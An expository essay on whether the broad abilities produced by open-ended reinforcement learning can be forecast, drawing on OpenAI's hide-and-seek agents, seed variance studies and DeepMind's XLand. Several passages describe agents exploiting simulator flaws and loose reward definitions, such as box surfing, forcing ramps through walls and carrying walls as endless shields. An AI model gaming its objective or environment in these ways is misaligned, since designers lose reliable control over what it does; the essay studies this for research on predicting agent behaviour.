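# Forecasting the general competences that open-ended training produces

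## Open-ended training and two levels of prediction

Open-ended training is a family of methods for training artificial agents in which the tasks or opponents keep changing in response to what the agents have learned. The agents may compete with one another, work through tasks that an algorithm generates, or evolve as rival programs. The designers choose the rules and starting conditions but not the later problems, and they often cannot predict which strategies will appear. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, warn that the starting conditions of such a system are so far removed from its eventual products that predicting the products may be intractable, but they allow that "higher-level regularities" may be predictable. If so, a designer who cannot foresee a strategy may still be able to foresee the broad kind of ability behind it, such as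 exploration, tool use, or gaining reward through an error in the simulator.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, called the reward. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a reward and a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

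Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. The usual measure is the expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where π is the policy, r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the benchmark task cheetah_run, for instance, the agent controls the joints of a simulated cheetah and earns reward for running forward fast. The reward depends on speed alone, so any gait that is fast enough will do. The designer has fixed what counts as success and left open how to achieve it, and this is where the trouble with prediction begins.

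### Self-play, autocurricula and procedural generation

An agent training on a fixed task eventually has nothing more to learn from it. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lone player who places black stones on a 19 by 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it can learn nothing further. If a second player places white stones, the game becomes Go, and every improvement by one player sets the other a new problem. Leibo and colleagues used the term "autocurriculum" for a sequence of new problems that learning agents keep creating for one another.

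The most common way to produce an autocurriculum is self-play, in which an agent trains against itself or past versions of itself. This gives it an opponent that is neither too strong nor too weak to learn from. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s and was the first program of its kind to compete with human experts.

Self-play does not guarantee endless novelty. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, once a population has settled on rock, paper gains the advantage, then scissors, then rock again. As Leibo and colleagues point out, the implementations may differ on each round while the underlying challenges repeat. Someone who had watched two rounds could predict the kind of challenge in the third and still be wrong about how the agents would meet it.

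New problems can also come from procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes tasks or worlds from a set of rules. A maze generator, for example, takes a size and a random number and lays out walls. A different number gives a different maze, so an agent that trains on thousands of mazes cannot rely on memorising one route. Some generators also respond to what the agents have learned. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these, POET, as a population of agents, each paired with its own terrain. POET makes small random changes to the terrains, looks for ones challenging enough to distinguish between the agents, and occasionally moves an agent onto another's terrain.

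### General competences and specific strategies

A general competence is a broad ability, such as exploration or tool use, that many different strategies can express. A specific strategy is one way of acting, such as riding a box over a wall. For the simulated cheetah, a particular gait is a strategy for running fast, which is the competence. A general forecast is a prediction, made before training, of whether a general competence will appear. To check it, researchers need a probe task, which is a test designed to show whether the trained agent has the competence.

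Where to draw the line between general and specific predictions is a matter of choice. "Uses a ramp" is general compared with "carries the ramp to the north wall" and specific compared with "uses tools". But in practice, runs that match at the general level can differ at the specific one. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that repeated runs of one algorithm on one task can reach similar returns yet behave differently. They built a training method that makes the runs behave more alike. Across 18 control tasks, including cheetah_run, it reduced the divergence between policies from different runs by up to a factor of a hundred without lowering performance. Most of that divergence had therefore contributed nothing to the score. The runs had reached the same competence by different strategies, and the reward did not favour any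 of them.

### Results that nobody foresaw and results that vary

People call a result "unpredictable" either because nobody expected it or because it comes out differently each time, and these reasons have little to do with each other.

The second depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights of the network. Runs with different seeds are repeats of one experiment. In *GzDRL* (2026), a study of training in the robot simulator Gazebo, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed gave learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs that differed only in their seeds spread widely. Results seem to vary more between runs in reinforcement learning than in other machine learning. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports smaller variation in supervised learning, where a model learns from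 labelled examples.

A result can surprise everyone and still recur. In the hide-and-seek game of Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, two late strategies took the designers by surprise, yet they plotted three seeds and called the whole progression "fairly robust" as long as the environment was randomised. (Three runs are not many. A strategy that appears in only half of all runs will turn up in three out of three one time in eight.)

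The reverse also happens, when every possible outcome is foreseeable but the particular one varies from run to run. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) had two agents each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Matching choices earned a full point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Pairs that trained together by self-play learned to match and earned the full point, but coordination collapsed when agents from separate runs were paired, because each run had settled on its own lever. Before training, anyone could have forecast that the agents would agree on one of the nine better levers, but would have had only a one-in-nine chance of naming it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes the same problem in the more complex cooperative card game Hanabi, where policies that score well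 together fail with partners that trained separately.

A single trial run will reveal an unforeseen strategy that recurs from run to run, and the designers can then expect it. If the strategy varies between runs, they need many runs to learn how often each one appears. For a finer test, Ecoffet and colleagues propose running an open-ended system for a fixed time, forking it into replicates with different seeds, and measuring how far the replicates drift apart.

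Results from language models suggest that competences, like strategies, can vary between training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many model sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, even where the typical result jumped. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found much the same in ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while at 160 million and 410 million parameters all ten did. Ten successes out of ten don't rule out failures in other runs, since a success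 rate of 74% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

Neither study concerns open-ended training, so the rates do not apply to it, but the form of the forecast does. Since a competence may appear under one seed and not another, a general forecast should state the probability that it appears rather than a yes or no.

### A definition of open-endedness

In a position paper from Google DeepMind, Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in terms of prediction. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and so on. In training, these could be the agent's policies at successive checkpoints. After seeing t artifacts, an observer has a statistical model that predicts any later artifact X<sub>T</sub>, and a loss function ℓ(t, T) measures how bad that prediction is. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if the sequence is novel and learnable.

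Novelty is the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's model at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a still less predictable one comes later. Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact stays fixed while the history grows, and the observer's predictions improve as it sees more. Hughes and colleagues concede that this condition is strict, because the expected loss must fall with every addition to the history. They offer a weaker version that only requires a rise in the loss to be improbable.

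Their example is a television that shows random noise. Once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, nothing on the screen is harder to predict than what came before, so the television is not novel. If somebody keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it is novel but not learnable, because earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one. Real systems may meet both conditions only for a while. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, a DeepMind agent that trains on generated 3D tasks, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which novelty levels off.

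Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep producing new and learnable policies without getting better at anything. They define the "bit-equivalent" of a level of expected reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions that earn it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. This is impossible with a finite set of actions, since picking one of 20 actions, for example, never takes more than ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). So far the definition covers only bandit problems, in which the agent chooses among actions in a situation that never changes, so it cannot yet be applied to a simulated world with moving objects. The objection is still sound, because novelty and learnability describe only how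 predictable a system is. Finding out whether its agents are becoming more competent requires a probe task.

### Predictability depends on the loss

The definition has no term for what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues leave that to the loss function, which scores predictions on whatever the observer cares about. In their example, an oracle knows the perfect strategy for Go. If it models only how often each policy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, would beat the oracle, it will never find a new policy novel. A human expert who tries to follow the moves will find novelty for a long time.

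A made-up system shows how sharp the difference can be. Suppose that at stage T an agent's strategy is to pick up a box and then make T turns, each to the left or right with equal chance, and that each stage keeps all the earlier turns and adds one. An observer who has watched t stages knows the first t turns and must guess the other T − t. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave the exact strategy, it is (T − t) ln 2. This loss rises without limit as T grows, so the system is novel, and falls as t grows, so the system is learnable. The system therefore stays open-ended for this observer forever. A second observer of the same agent predicts only whether the strategy moves an object, and correctly answers "yes" at every stage. The loss is always zero, so no later strategy is harder to predict than an earlier one, and the novelty condition fails from the start.

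A less artificial example comes from physics. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of cells holding 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Some of these rules produce patterns that look random, and for at least one of them there is in general no way to know the state after a million steps except to compute all million. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a rule that would correctly govern the coarse cells. They found one for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, looks random, but if its cells are grouped in threes and each group is replaced by 1 only when all three cells are 1, the result obeys rule 128, which soon settles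 into a steady state. This shows that a system's coarse behaviour can be predictable even when its detailed behaviour is intractable. It is not evidence that training runs have predictable coarse features, since these automata are tiny deterministic systems.

Hughes and colleagues' definition requires the loss to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system. This is important for forecasters because an observer could otherwise wait for the results, find a category that fits them all, and report that the system had been predictable.

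### What a broad forecast is worth

Suppose that training will end in one of 20 equally likely strategies and that 16 of them involve moving an object. A forecaster who names one exact strategy will be right 5% of the time. A forecaster who says "moves an object" will be right 80% of the time. The gap also shows up in the expected log loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Spreading belief evenly over the 20 strategies costs ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Giving 80% to "moves an object" costs

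$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.5 \text{ nats}.$$

The second forecaster's number is smaller because the question is easier; both forecasters know the same things about the 20 strategies. Learning whether the strategy moves an object removes, on average, 0.5 of the 3.0 nats of uncertainty about which strategy it is, leaving 2.5, so it hardly helps somebody who has to prepare for the particular strategy.

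Widening the category makes the forecast less informative. A correct forecast that the strategy will fall within a group of k narrows the field from 20 to k, a gain of ln(20/k) nats.

| Strategies in the category | Chance that the forecast is right | Information gained if it is right (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.61 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.22 |
| 19 | 95% | 0.05 |
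| 20 | 100% | 0 |

The last row is a forecast that the agent will do something. Israeli and Goldenfeld found an equivalent forecast for rule 110, the automaton for which no general shortcut exists. They grouped its cells in fives and wrote 1 for the pattern 01010 and 0 for everything else. Rule 110 never generates that pattern, so every coarse cell stays 0 after the first step. The coarse forecast is perfect but, as they acknowledge, trivial.

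A high success rate is therefore not evidence of foresight by itself. It has to be compared with a base rate, the frequency that someone with no special insight would have expected. The base rate might come from earlier runs in similar environments, or from an untrained agent that bumps into objects by chance. If the base rate for moving an object is already 80%, the forecast in the example adds nothing. If it is 50%, always answering "50%" gives an average loss of 0.69 nats, and the forecaster who answers 80% improves on that by 0.19. Overconfidence can erase this advantage. A forecaster who said 99% where the truth was 80% would average a loss of 0.93 nats, which is worse than always answering 50%.

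A general forecast therefore deserves credit only if it could have failed and it beats a base rate that its author stated beforehand. This requires choosing the competence, the probe task and the pass mark before training starts, and giving a probability that can be checked by running the training with different seeds. "The agents will develop adaptive behaviour" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. A forecast specific enough to deserve credit, and which might well be false, is "In at least eight of ten seeds, the trained agents will carry a box to a wall that they could not otherwise cross, something untrained agents do in fewer than one episode in a hundred."

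## Hide-and-seek: expected tool use, unexpected strategies

The hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published in 2019 is a useful first case because the researchers have said roughly what they expected. They put movable boxes and ramps in a simulated arena, gave no reward for touching them, and had two teams of agents play each other hundreds of millions of times. The agents used the boxes and ramps as tools, as the researchers had expected, but some of the ways they used them surprised the researchers.

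### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena, built in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. This is the preparation phase, in which the hiders can run away or rearrange the arena. At every later step t, the reward depends on who can see whom:

$$r_t^{\text{hider}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if no seeker sees any hider} \\ -1 & \text{if a seeker sees at least one hider} \end{cases} \qquad r_t^{\text{seeker}} = -\,r_t^{\text{hider}}.$$

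Everyone on a team gets the same reward, so a hider loses a point when a seeker spots its teammate. If the hiders stay out of sight for all 144 remaining steps, each hider earns 144 points and each seeker loses 144. Agents also receive a penalty for going too far outside the play area.

Besides the boxes and ramps, the arena has fixed walls and rooms, which a program lays out at random. An agent can move and turn, grab the nearest object so that it moves with the agent, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Any agent can still climb a locked ramp, which turned out to be important.

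Each agent receives the positions and velocities of the objects and other agents in its field of view, rather than images, and acts on these observations and its own memory. The agents train by self-play with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation, so that the algorithm can reinforce actions that turn out better than the estimate. According to OpenAI's post about the experiment, the critic also receives information hidden from the agent, such as the position of an opponent behind a wall. The agents do not need the critic after training.

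### Six stages

Baker and colleagues divide the training into six stages. The episode count for the sixth comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), an article based on interviews with the team.

| Stage | What the agents learn | Episodes since the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | Early in training |
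| Forts | Hiders barricade themselves behind locked boxes | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb into the forts by ramp | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders lock the ramps out of the way | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the forts | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can move | About 458 million |

Hiders need to stay out of the seekers' sight, so they benefit from anything that blocks the view. They learned to drag boxes into doorways, or to push several together against a wall, and then lock them. This almost completely protects them from seekers that stay on the ground, since the seekers cannot unlock the boxes or see through them. The seekers could then improve only by getting over the barrier, and they learned to push a ramp up against the fort, climb it and jump in. The hiders responded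 by using part of the preparation phase to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

The seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn to counter the forts with ramps, while the hiders needed only 10 million to learn to counter the ramps. This is probably because a ramp doesn't help a seeker until the seeker has moved it to the right place, climbed it and jumped, all in one episode, whereas a hider benefits as soon as it makes any one of those steps harder.

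No new stage appeared for about the next 270 million episodes. Then the seekers learned to exploit a loophole in how agents move. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allows this whether or not the agent is standing on the ground. If the agent is standing on a box while grabbing it, the box moves too. The seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, which they could still climb but not move, then step from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter, so that the seekers had nothing to ride.

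The long gap matters to anyone forecasting from a trial run. More strategies emerged after 300 million episodes, but if the team had stopped there, they would have seen four stages followed by a quiet period longer than all the training before it. They would have had good reason to think the agents had exhausted the environment.

The researchers would have had no warning of these strategies from the score. The two teams' rewards always cancel out, so the score stays flat whether both sides improve at the same rate or neither improves. OpenAI therefore tracked statistics such as how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. It notes that these can be ambiguous too, because the distance a box has moved doesn't show where it went. The researchers could use the statistics to date each strategy once somebody had watched it and named it, but not to list the strategies in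 advance.

### What the designers expected

All the evidence about what the designers expected comes from statements they made after training. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted that the agents would hide, chase and build forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them. Baker and colleagues write that they originally believed ramp defence would be the last stage. Speaking to Quanta about box surfing, Bowen Baker said, "We were not expecting that to happen." According to OpenAI's post, the six strategies include some "we did not know our environment supported".

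The designers had at least two expectations. They were right about the kind of behaviour that would appear but wrong about where the sequence would end, even though they had written the rules, knew the action set and had already watched four stages.

Neither expectation meets the previous section's standard for a general forecast, because the team published no probability, pass mark or number of episodes by which forts should appear. Calling ramp use unsurprising afterwards is also easier than predicting it. The reports of surprise may be more reliable, since the designers were admitting that they had misjudged their own environment, though a surprise also makes a better story.

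The correct expectation of tool use also followed partly from the arena's design. The designers put ramps in a world full of walls, and two of the three kinds of action, grabbing and locking, only affect objects. An agent that never used tools would have left most of its abilities unused. The base rate for "the agents will do something useful with the objects" is therefore high, perhaps very high, even before considering the effect of competition.

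The designers had also revised the arena in response to earlier agents' behaviour. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, the first versions had no outer boundary. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The designers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. After that, the agents began to develop new strategies with the objects, "as the researchers had hoped".

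Rebuilding an environment until it produces interesting behaviour is ordinary engineering, but it affects how much credit the forecast deserves. If designers discard the versions in which agents do something unwanted, the version they keep will tend to produce the behaviour they hoped for. A fair success rate should include the discarded versions.

Including the boundless arena would count against only the more specific prediction. The hiders there built no forts, and nobody needed a ramp. But a hider that carries a wall around as a shield is certainly using a tool, so the general expectation held in a version of the game that the designers considered broken.

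### The food-protection game

Baker and colleagues also tried several variants of the game, one of which serves as a second test of the same expectation. In it, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The designers expected them to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead used the movable objects to trap the seekers in a corner.

The solution is easy to understand in hindsight. A barrier keeps the seekers away from the food whether it encloses the food or the seekers, and a corner already provides two of the walls. The rules did not require the fort to be around the food. The designers seem to have pictured how a person would guard something and overlooked an easier arrangement that satisfied the same reward.

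How well the designers' foresight looks depends on how broadly one words the prediction:

| Prediction | Hide-and-seek | Food protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents will use objects to gain an advantage | Correct | Correct |
| The hiders will build barriers | Correct | Correct |
| The hiders will build a fort around whatever they are protecting | Correct | Wrong |
| Ramp defence will be the last new strategy | Wrong | Does not apply |

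The designers reported having made predictions close to the last two. The first two are reconstructions written with knowledge of the results, but they suggest what a useful forecast might have looked like. "The hiders will build barriers" is narrower than "the agents will use tools" and could easily have been wrong, for instance if the hiders had learned to keep out of the way instead. It would also have been of some practical use, because it would have given someone responsible for the seekers' freedom of movement a reason to ask what else the hiders might wall in.

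Box surfing would have been harder to forecast at any level of description. It is tool use, because the seeker rides a box to reach a goal. It is also flaw exploitation, because it works only if an agent can propel itself while standing on the object it is holding. Baker and colleagues mention surfing among the ways in which agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment's design. The hiders also found a flaw: by pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, they could force it through the wall and out of play. A forecaster who expected tool use could count surfing as a success, and so could one who expected the agents to find errors in the simulator. If the same event can count as a success for two different general forecasts, a tally of successes will overstate how much either forecaster knew.

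### Conditions for the later stages

The full sequence recurred in three runs, all of which used the same design choices. When the team changed those choices, the sequence often stopped early.

One of these choices was how much to vary the environment between episodes. The researchers could randomise team sizes, box shapes, starting positions and wall layouts. They counted six stages, four or only two, depending on how much of this variation they kept. With less variation, the hiders sometimes settled on a simpler strategy of running away while holding boxes as movable shields. This may be because a routine that works once will keep working in an arena that hardly changes, and the opposing team gets less practice in unusual situations that might lead to a new strategy.

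If the sequence had ended after two stages, only the hiders would have used tools, because they build their forts in the second stage and the seekers use no tools until later. The forecast "The agents will use tools" would then be true only of the hiders, which is a good reason for a forecast to name the agents it is about.

Batch size, the number of samples the algorithm averages over before it changes the policy, also mattered. Each sample was ten consecutive steps from one agent's episode. OpenAI reports that agents trained with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 samples never reached ramp defence in the episodes allotted. At 32,000 and above they did, and larger batches reduced the hours of training much more than the number of episodes. With the standard batch of 64,000, the agents took about 132 million episodes to reach ramp defence in this comparison, but about 110 million in the main account,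 so the episode counts for the stages are rough.

Small batches probably fail because early successes are rare. If a seeker climbs into a fort by accident once in many thousands of episodes, a small batch will usually contain no example of it, and when it does contain one, noise from the other episodes can push the policy in another direction. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who predicted ramp defence would have been right at a batch size of 32,000 and wrong at 16,000, although the game is the same. An engineer might choose the batch size to fit the available hardware.

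When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agent itself could observe, training at the same scale stalled before the later stages. A seeker facing a closed fort cannot tell whether the hiders are inside, and a critic with the same limitation cannot easily estimate whether the seeker's last move was good. The team also found that smaller design decisions, such as the minimum number of elongated boxes or whether teammates shared a lock, could greatly increase the experience the agents needed.

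These results don't show that the later stages were impossible under the other settings. The runs had a limited budget, and some might have reached those stages eventually. Every forecast is about a run of finite length, so it should include the budget as well as the rules of the game.

A partial replication is some evidence that the early stages did not depend on OpenAI's private training software. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, built their own distributed reinforcement learning system and ran hide-and-seek on it with the original environment settings, network and training parameters. Their agents went through running and chasing, box locking, ramp use and ramp locking, in that order, and reached ramp locking up to five times faster than OpenAI's had. The team found that this progression required batches on the order of 320,000 steps, which matches the 32,000 ten-step samples at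 which OpenAI's runs began to succeed.

Mei and colleagues then doubled the size of the playground without lengthening the episodes, so the hiders had to find objects across a larger area in the same preparation time. The agents still learned to lock the ramps, although it took them almost twice as long with the same computing resources. This result is better evidence for a general forecast than another run of the original game, because nobody had tuned the rules to the larger map. The replication is not fully independent, as Yi Wu is an author of both papers. It also covers only the four stages that had not surprised the original designers, so it provides no new evidence about how reliably box surfing appears.

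### Competition compared with curiosity

If agents would have used the objects in much the same way without any opponents, the forecast "competition will lead to tool use" would owe little to competition. Baker and colleagues tested this by training agents in the same kind of environment with a reward for novelty instead of a game to win. In their main comparison they used count-based exploration, in which the agent keeps a count N(s) of how often it has visited each state s and earns more for states it has seldom visited. A common choice for the reward is

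$$r(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

so that the first visit to a state earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

The result depended on what counted as a state. In one version, OpenAI explains, a state consisted only of the positions of the boxes on the floor. The agents could reach a new state only by moving boxes, and they did move them, though without any apparent purpose. In another version, the state included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. The agents then had many easier ways to reach a new state, such as turning around in a different spot, and they interacted with the boxes less.

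This helps establish the base rate for moving objects, which is common among agents that have no use for them. A probe task that only measured how far the boxes moved would therefore not distinguish tool use from aimless movement. Curiosity did not lead agents to arrange the boxes into a closed shelter, so a forecast of shelter-building was somewhat informative, even in an arena full of building materials.

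The comparison is weaker evidence on whether competition is better at producing tool use in general. A shelter is useful only to an agent that others are looking for, and the curious agents had nobody to hide from. OpenAI judged the hide-and-seek behaviour more "human interpretable", which is fair, but people play hide-and-seek, and the designers chose it partly for that reason. A different game might have favoured the curious agents.

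### A general competence or a set of local habits

The results so far support the forecast that teams competing in a varied world with movable objects will find uses for those objects if the training is large enough. They don't show whether the trained agents are good at using objects in general. A seeker that climbs a ramp whenever it meets a fort might be able to use ramps for other purposes, or it might have learned only this routine.

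Baker and colleagues built five probe tasks to find out. In each, a single agent faced a new problem with its own reward:

- **Object counting.** The agent is fixed in place, watches boxes move out of sight to the left or right, and must report how many went each way. This tests whether it remembers objects that it can no longer see.
- **Lock and return.** The agent must find a hidden box, lock it and go back to where it started.
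- **Sequential lock.** The agent must lock several boxes in a certain order without being told the order, and so has to remember which ones it has tried.
- **Construction from a blueprint.** The agent must place boxes on marked target sites.
- **Shelter construction.** The agent must build a shelter around a cylinder.

The team gave the hide-and-seek agents further training on each task and compared them with agents that had trained on count-based exploration and agents that started from random weights. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on lock and return, sequential lock and the blueprint task. On object counting, they did slightly worse than the agents trained on count-based exploration. On shelter construction, they reached the same level as the agents that started from random weights, but slightly more slowly.

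The shelter result is the strongest evidence against a general competence. The agents were trained in a game where hiders mainly built shelters, but that experience did not help them shelter a cylinder. OpenAI concedes that the agent can clearly move objects precisely, but cannot apply this skill in other contexts after a small amount of further training.

The team also tested agents from each of the six stages on the same tasks. Agents from later stages tended to do better on the navigation tasks, which rely on memory, but performance on the manipulation tasks was unrelated to stage. An agent from the box-surfing stage was not reliably better at placing boxes than one from a much earlier stage, although it used far more elaborate strategies in the game. If a single growing ability to use tools had produced forts, then ramps, then surfing, the manipulation scores should have risen across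 the stages.

Baker and colleagues think the network stored its skills in an entangled form that is hard to adapt. They conjecture that the three gains came from reusing the network's learned representations of its surroundings, and that gains on the other tasks would have required reusing the skills themselves. If so, even the three gains are not evidence of transferable tool use.

The probe tasks may understate how general the agents' abilities were. Within hide-and-seek, the agents coped with new room layouts, different numbers of boxes and changing teams, so they had learned something more general than a fixed series of movements, such as how to build a barrier in an unfamiliar room. The probe tasks also changed many things at once, including the reward, the presence of teammates and opponents, and the purpose of the objects. An agent might fail to improve on them because the extra training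 disrupted its old skills before it could use them. Changing one thing at a time, for example by keeping the game and replacing the ramps with stairs, would show more precisely how far the ability extends.

The roboticist Marc Toussaint raised the same issue when Quanta Magazine asked for an outside opinion. He distinguished between evolving agents "for one particular niche" and giving them the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems on the spot in unfamiliar situations. The results of the five tasks suggest that the hide-and-seek agents are mostly adapted to one niche. Igor Mordatch, who co-wrote the paper, told the magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that their knowledge might not be organised the way a human's is.

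What an agent learns from a game also seems to depend on its own limitations, which a forecast based only on the game's rules would miss. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) trained a hider that saw its surroundings in first person and had to escape a seeker following fixed rules. The hider could only move and turn, so it could not use tools. The researchers varied its abilities and tested how well its internal features encoded facts about the game, such as the seeker's presence. The hider's strategy and the usefulness of its features both changed with its abilities, and a weaker hider could end up with more useful features.

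### Agents that already know about tools

A recent successor to this work, described in the MirroS lab's technical report *AgentGarten* (2026), instead starts with an agent based on a foundation model, a large network already trained on data from much of the web. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Each sees only first-person video images of the arena and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the hider and the seeker each review what went wrong and add notes to a "playbook", which the players in the next round receive.

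In the run that *AgentGarten* describes, the hiders were building shelters out of panels by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively. *AgentGarten* warns against reading these numbers as a ratio of efficiency, since the 2019 agents started from random weights and had to discover everything, while a foundation model already has abstract knowledge of ramps and walls and only has to learn to act on it. The older agents also had the advantage of receiving exact positions, while the new ones had to work from images.

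This is a mixed test of a general forecast. By 2026, anyone who knew the earlier experiment would have predicted shelters and ramps, and both appeared in the same order with a completely different kind of learner. But the hide-and-seek experiment had been famous for seven years, and the model's training data may well have included accounts of it. If so, the second result is not fully independent of the first. There is also only one recorded run of the game, and the report compares milestones only up to ramp use, so it offers no comparison for box surfing.

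One episode from the run does bear on Toussaint's distinction. A seeker placed a ramp, jumped and fell short of the wall, then moved the ramp closer and tried again. Adjusting a tool after a failed attempt looks more like solving a problem on the spot than anything the 2019 agents showed in their five tests. The researchers used the same procedure in four other worlds, including one in which the agent operates a wheel loader to push rocks onto pads and deliver one behind a wall. Its scores over four rounds were 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100. Each round was a single episode, so the last score could be partly luck, but the agent was at least using objects for a purpose unrelated to hiding.

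In these agents, tool use looks more like a general competence. Most of the generality probably came from pretraining, and the game gave them practice in applying it. The 2019 agents trained only on the game, where they learned how to win at hide-and-seek.

In its post on the transfer tests, OpenAI's team wrote that they expected agents' skills to become more generalisable as environments became more diverse and agents had to use their skills in more contexts. They released the five tasks so that others could measure progress. This general forecast was made before the relevant training and included tasks for testing it, but it gave no number. To test it, researchers would have to vary the goals of the game as well as the walls and boxes, as DeepMind later did in XLand, where hide-and-seek was one of a great many games.

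## XLand: experimentation in agents trained on generated games

DeepMind introduced XLand in 2021. Its goals change along with the arena, so an agent cannot get far with a routine that suits only one game. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a vast number of these games and reported, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, several behaviours that seemed to help in many of them. The most striking was experimentation, in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation would rearrange objects until it had met its goal. This is less surprising given that the team had trained the early agents with an objective designed to encourage exploration.

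### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of other players. The world is a 3D landscape of flat tiles and ramps, laid out by an algorithm that follows rules about which tiles can be neighbors. A grid of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10<sup>16</sup> possible layouts. The algorithm also scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs that players can pick up. Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point. Training leaves out layouts in which a target sits on a floor with no way up to it or a pit has no way out.

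The game gives each player a goal, built from four relations: being near something, being on a floor, seeing something and holding something. Applied to the players, objects and floors, these relations yield 212 basic conditions, such as "the purple sphere is near the black pyramid". A goal in the team's tests offers up to three options, each of which combines up to three conditions or their negations. If φ<sub>ij</sub>(s) is 1 when condition j of option i holds in state s, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

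$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \varphi_{ij}(s).$$

The minimum is 1 only if every condition in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time, and the player earns this reward at each step. Hide-and-seek needs only one condition per player, which is seeing the opponent for the seeker and not being seen for the hider. With three options of three conditions each, there are more than 10<sup>37</sup> different two-player games.

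An agent receives a small first-person image, information about what it is holding, and its own goal. It does not receive the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

### Selecting tasks and training in generations

Most tasks drawn at random from such a large space would be too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The team therefore filtered them. For each proposed task, the training system ran ten episodes with the current agent and ten with a policy that acts at random, and kept the task only if it passed three tests:

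- The agent seldom gets a high score.
- The agent often beats the random policy by some margin.
- The random policy has a low average score.

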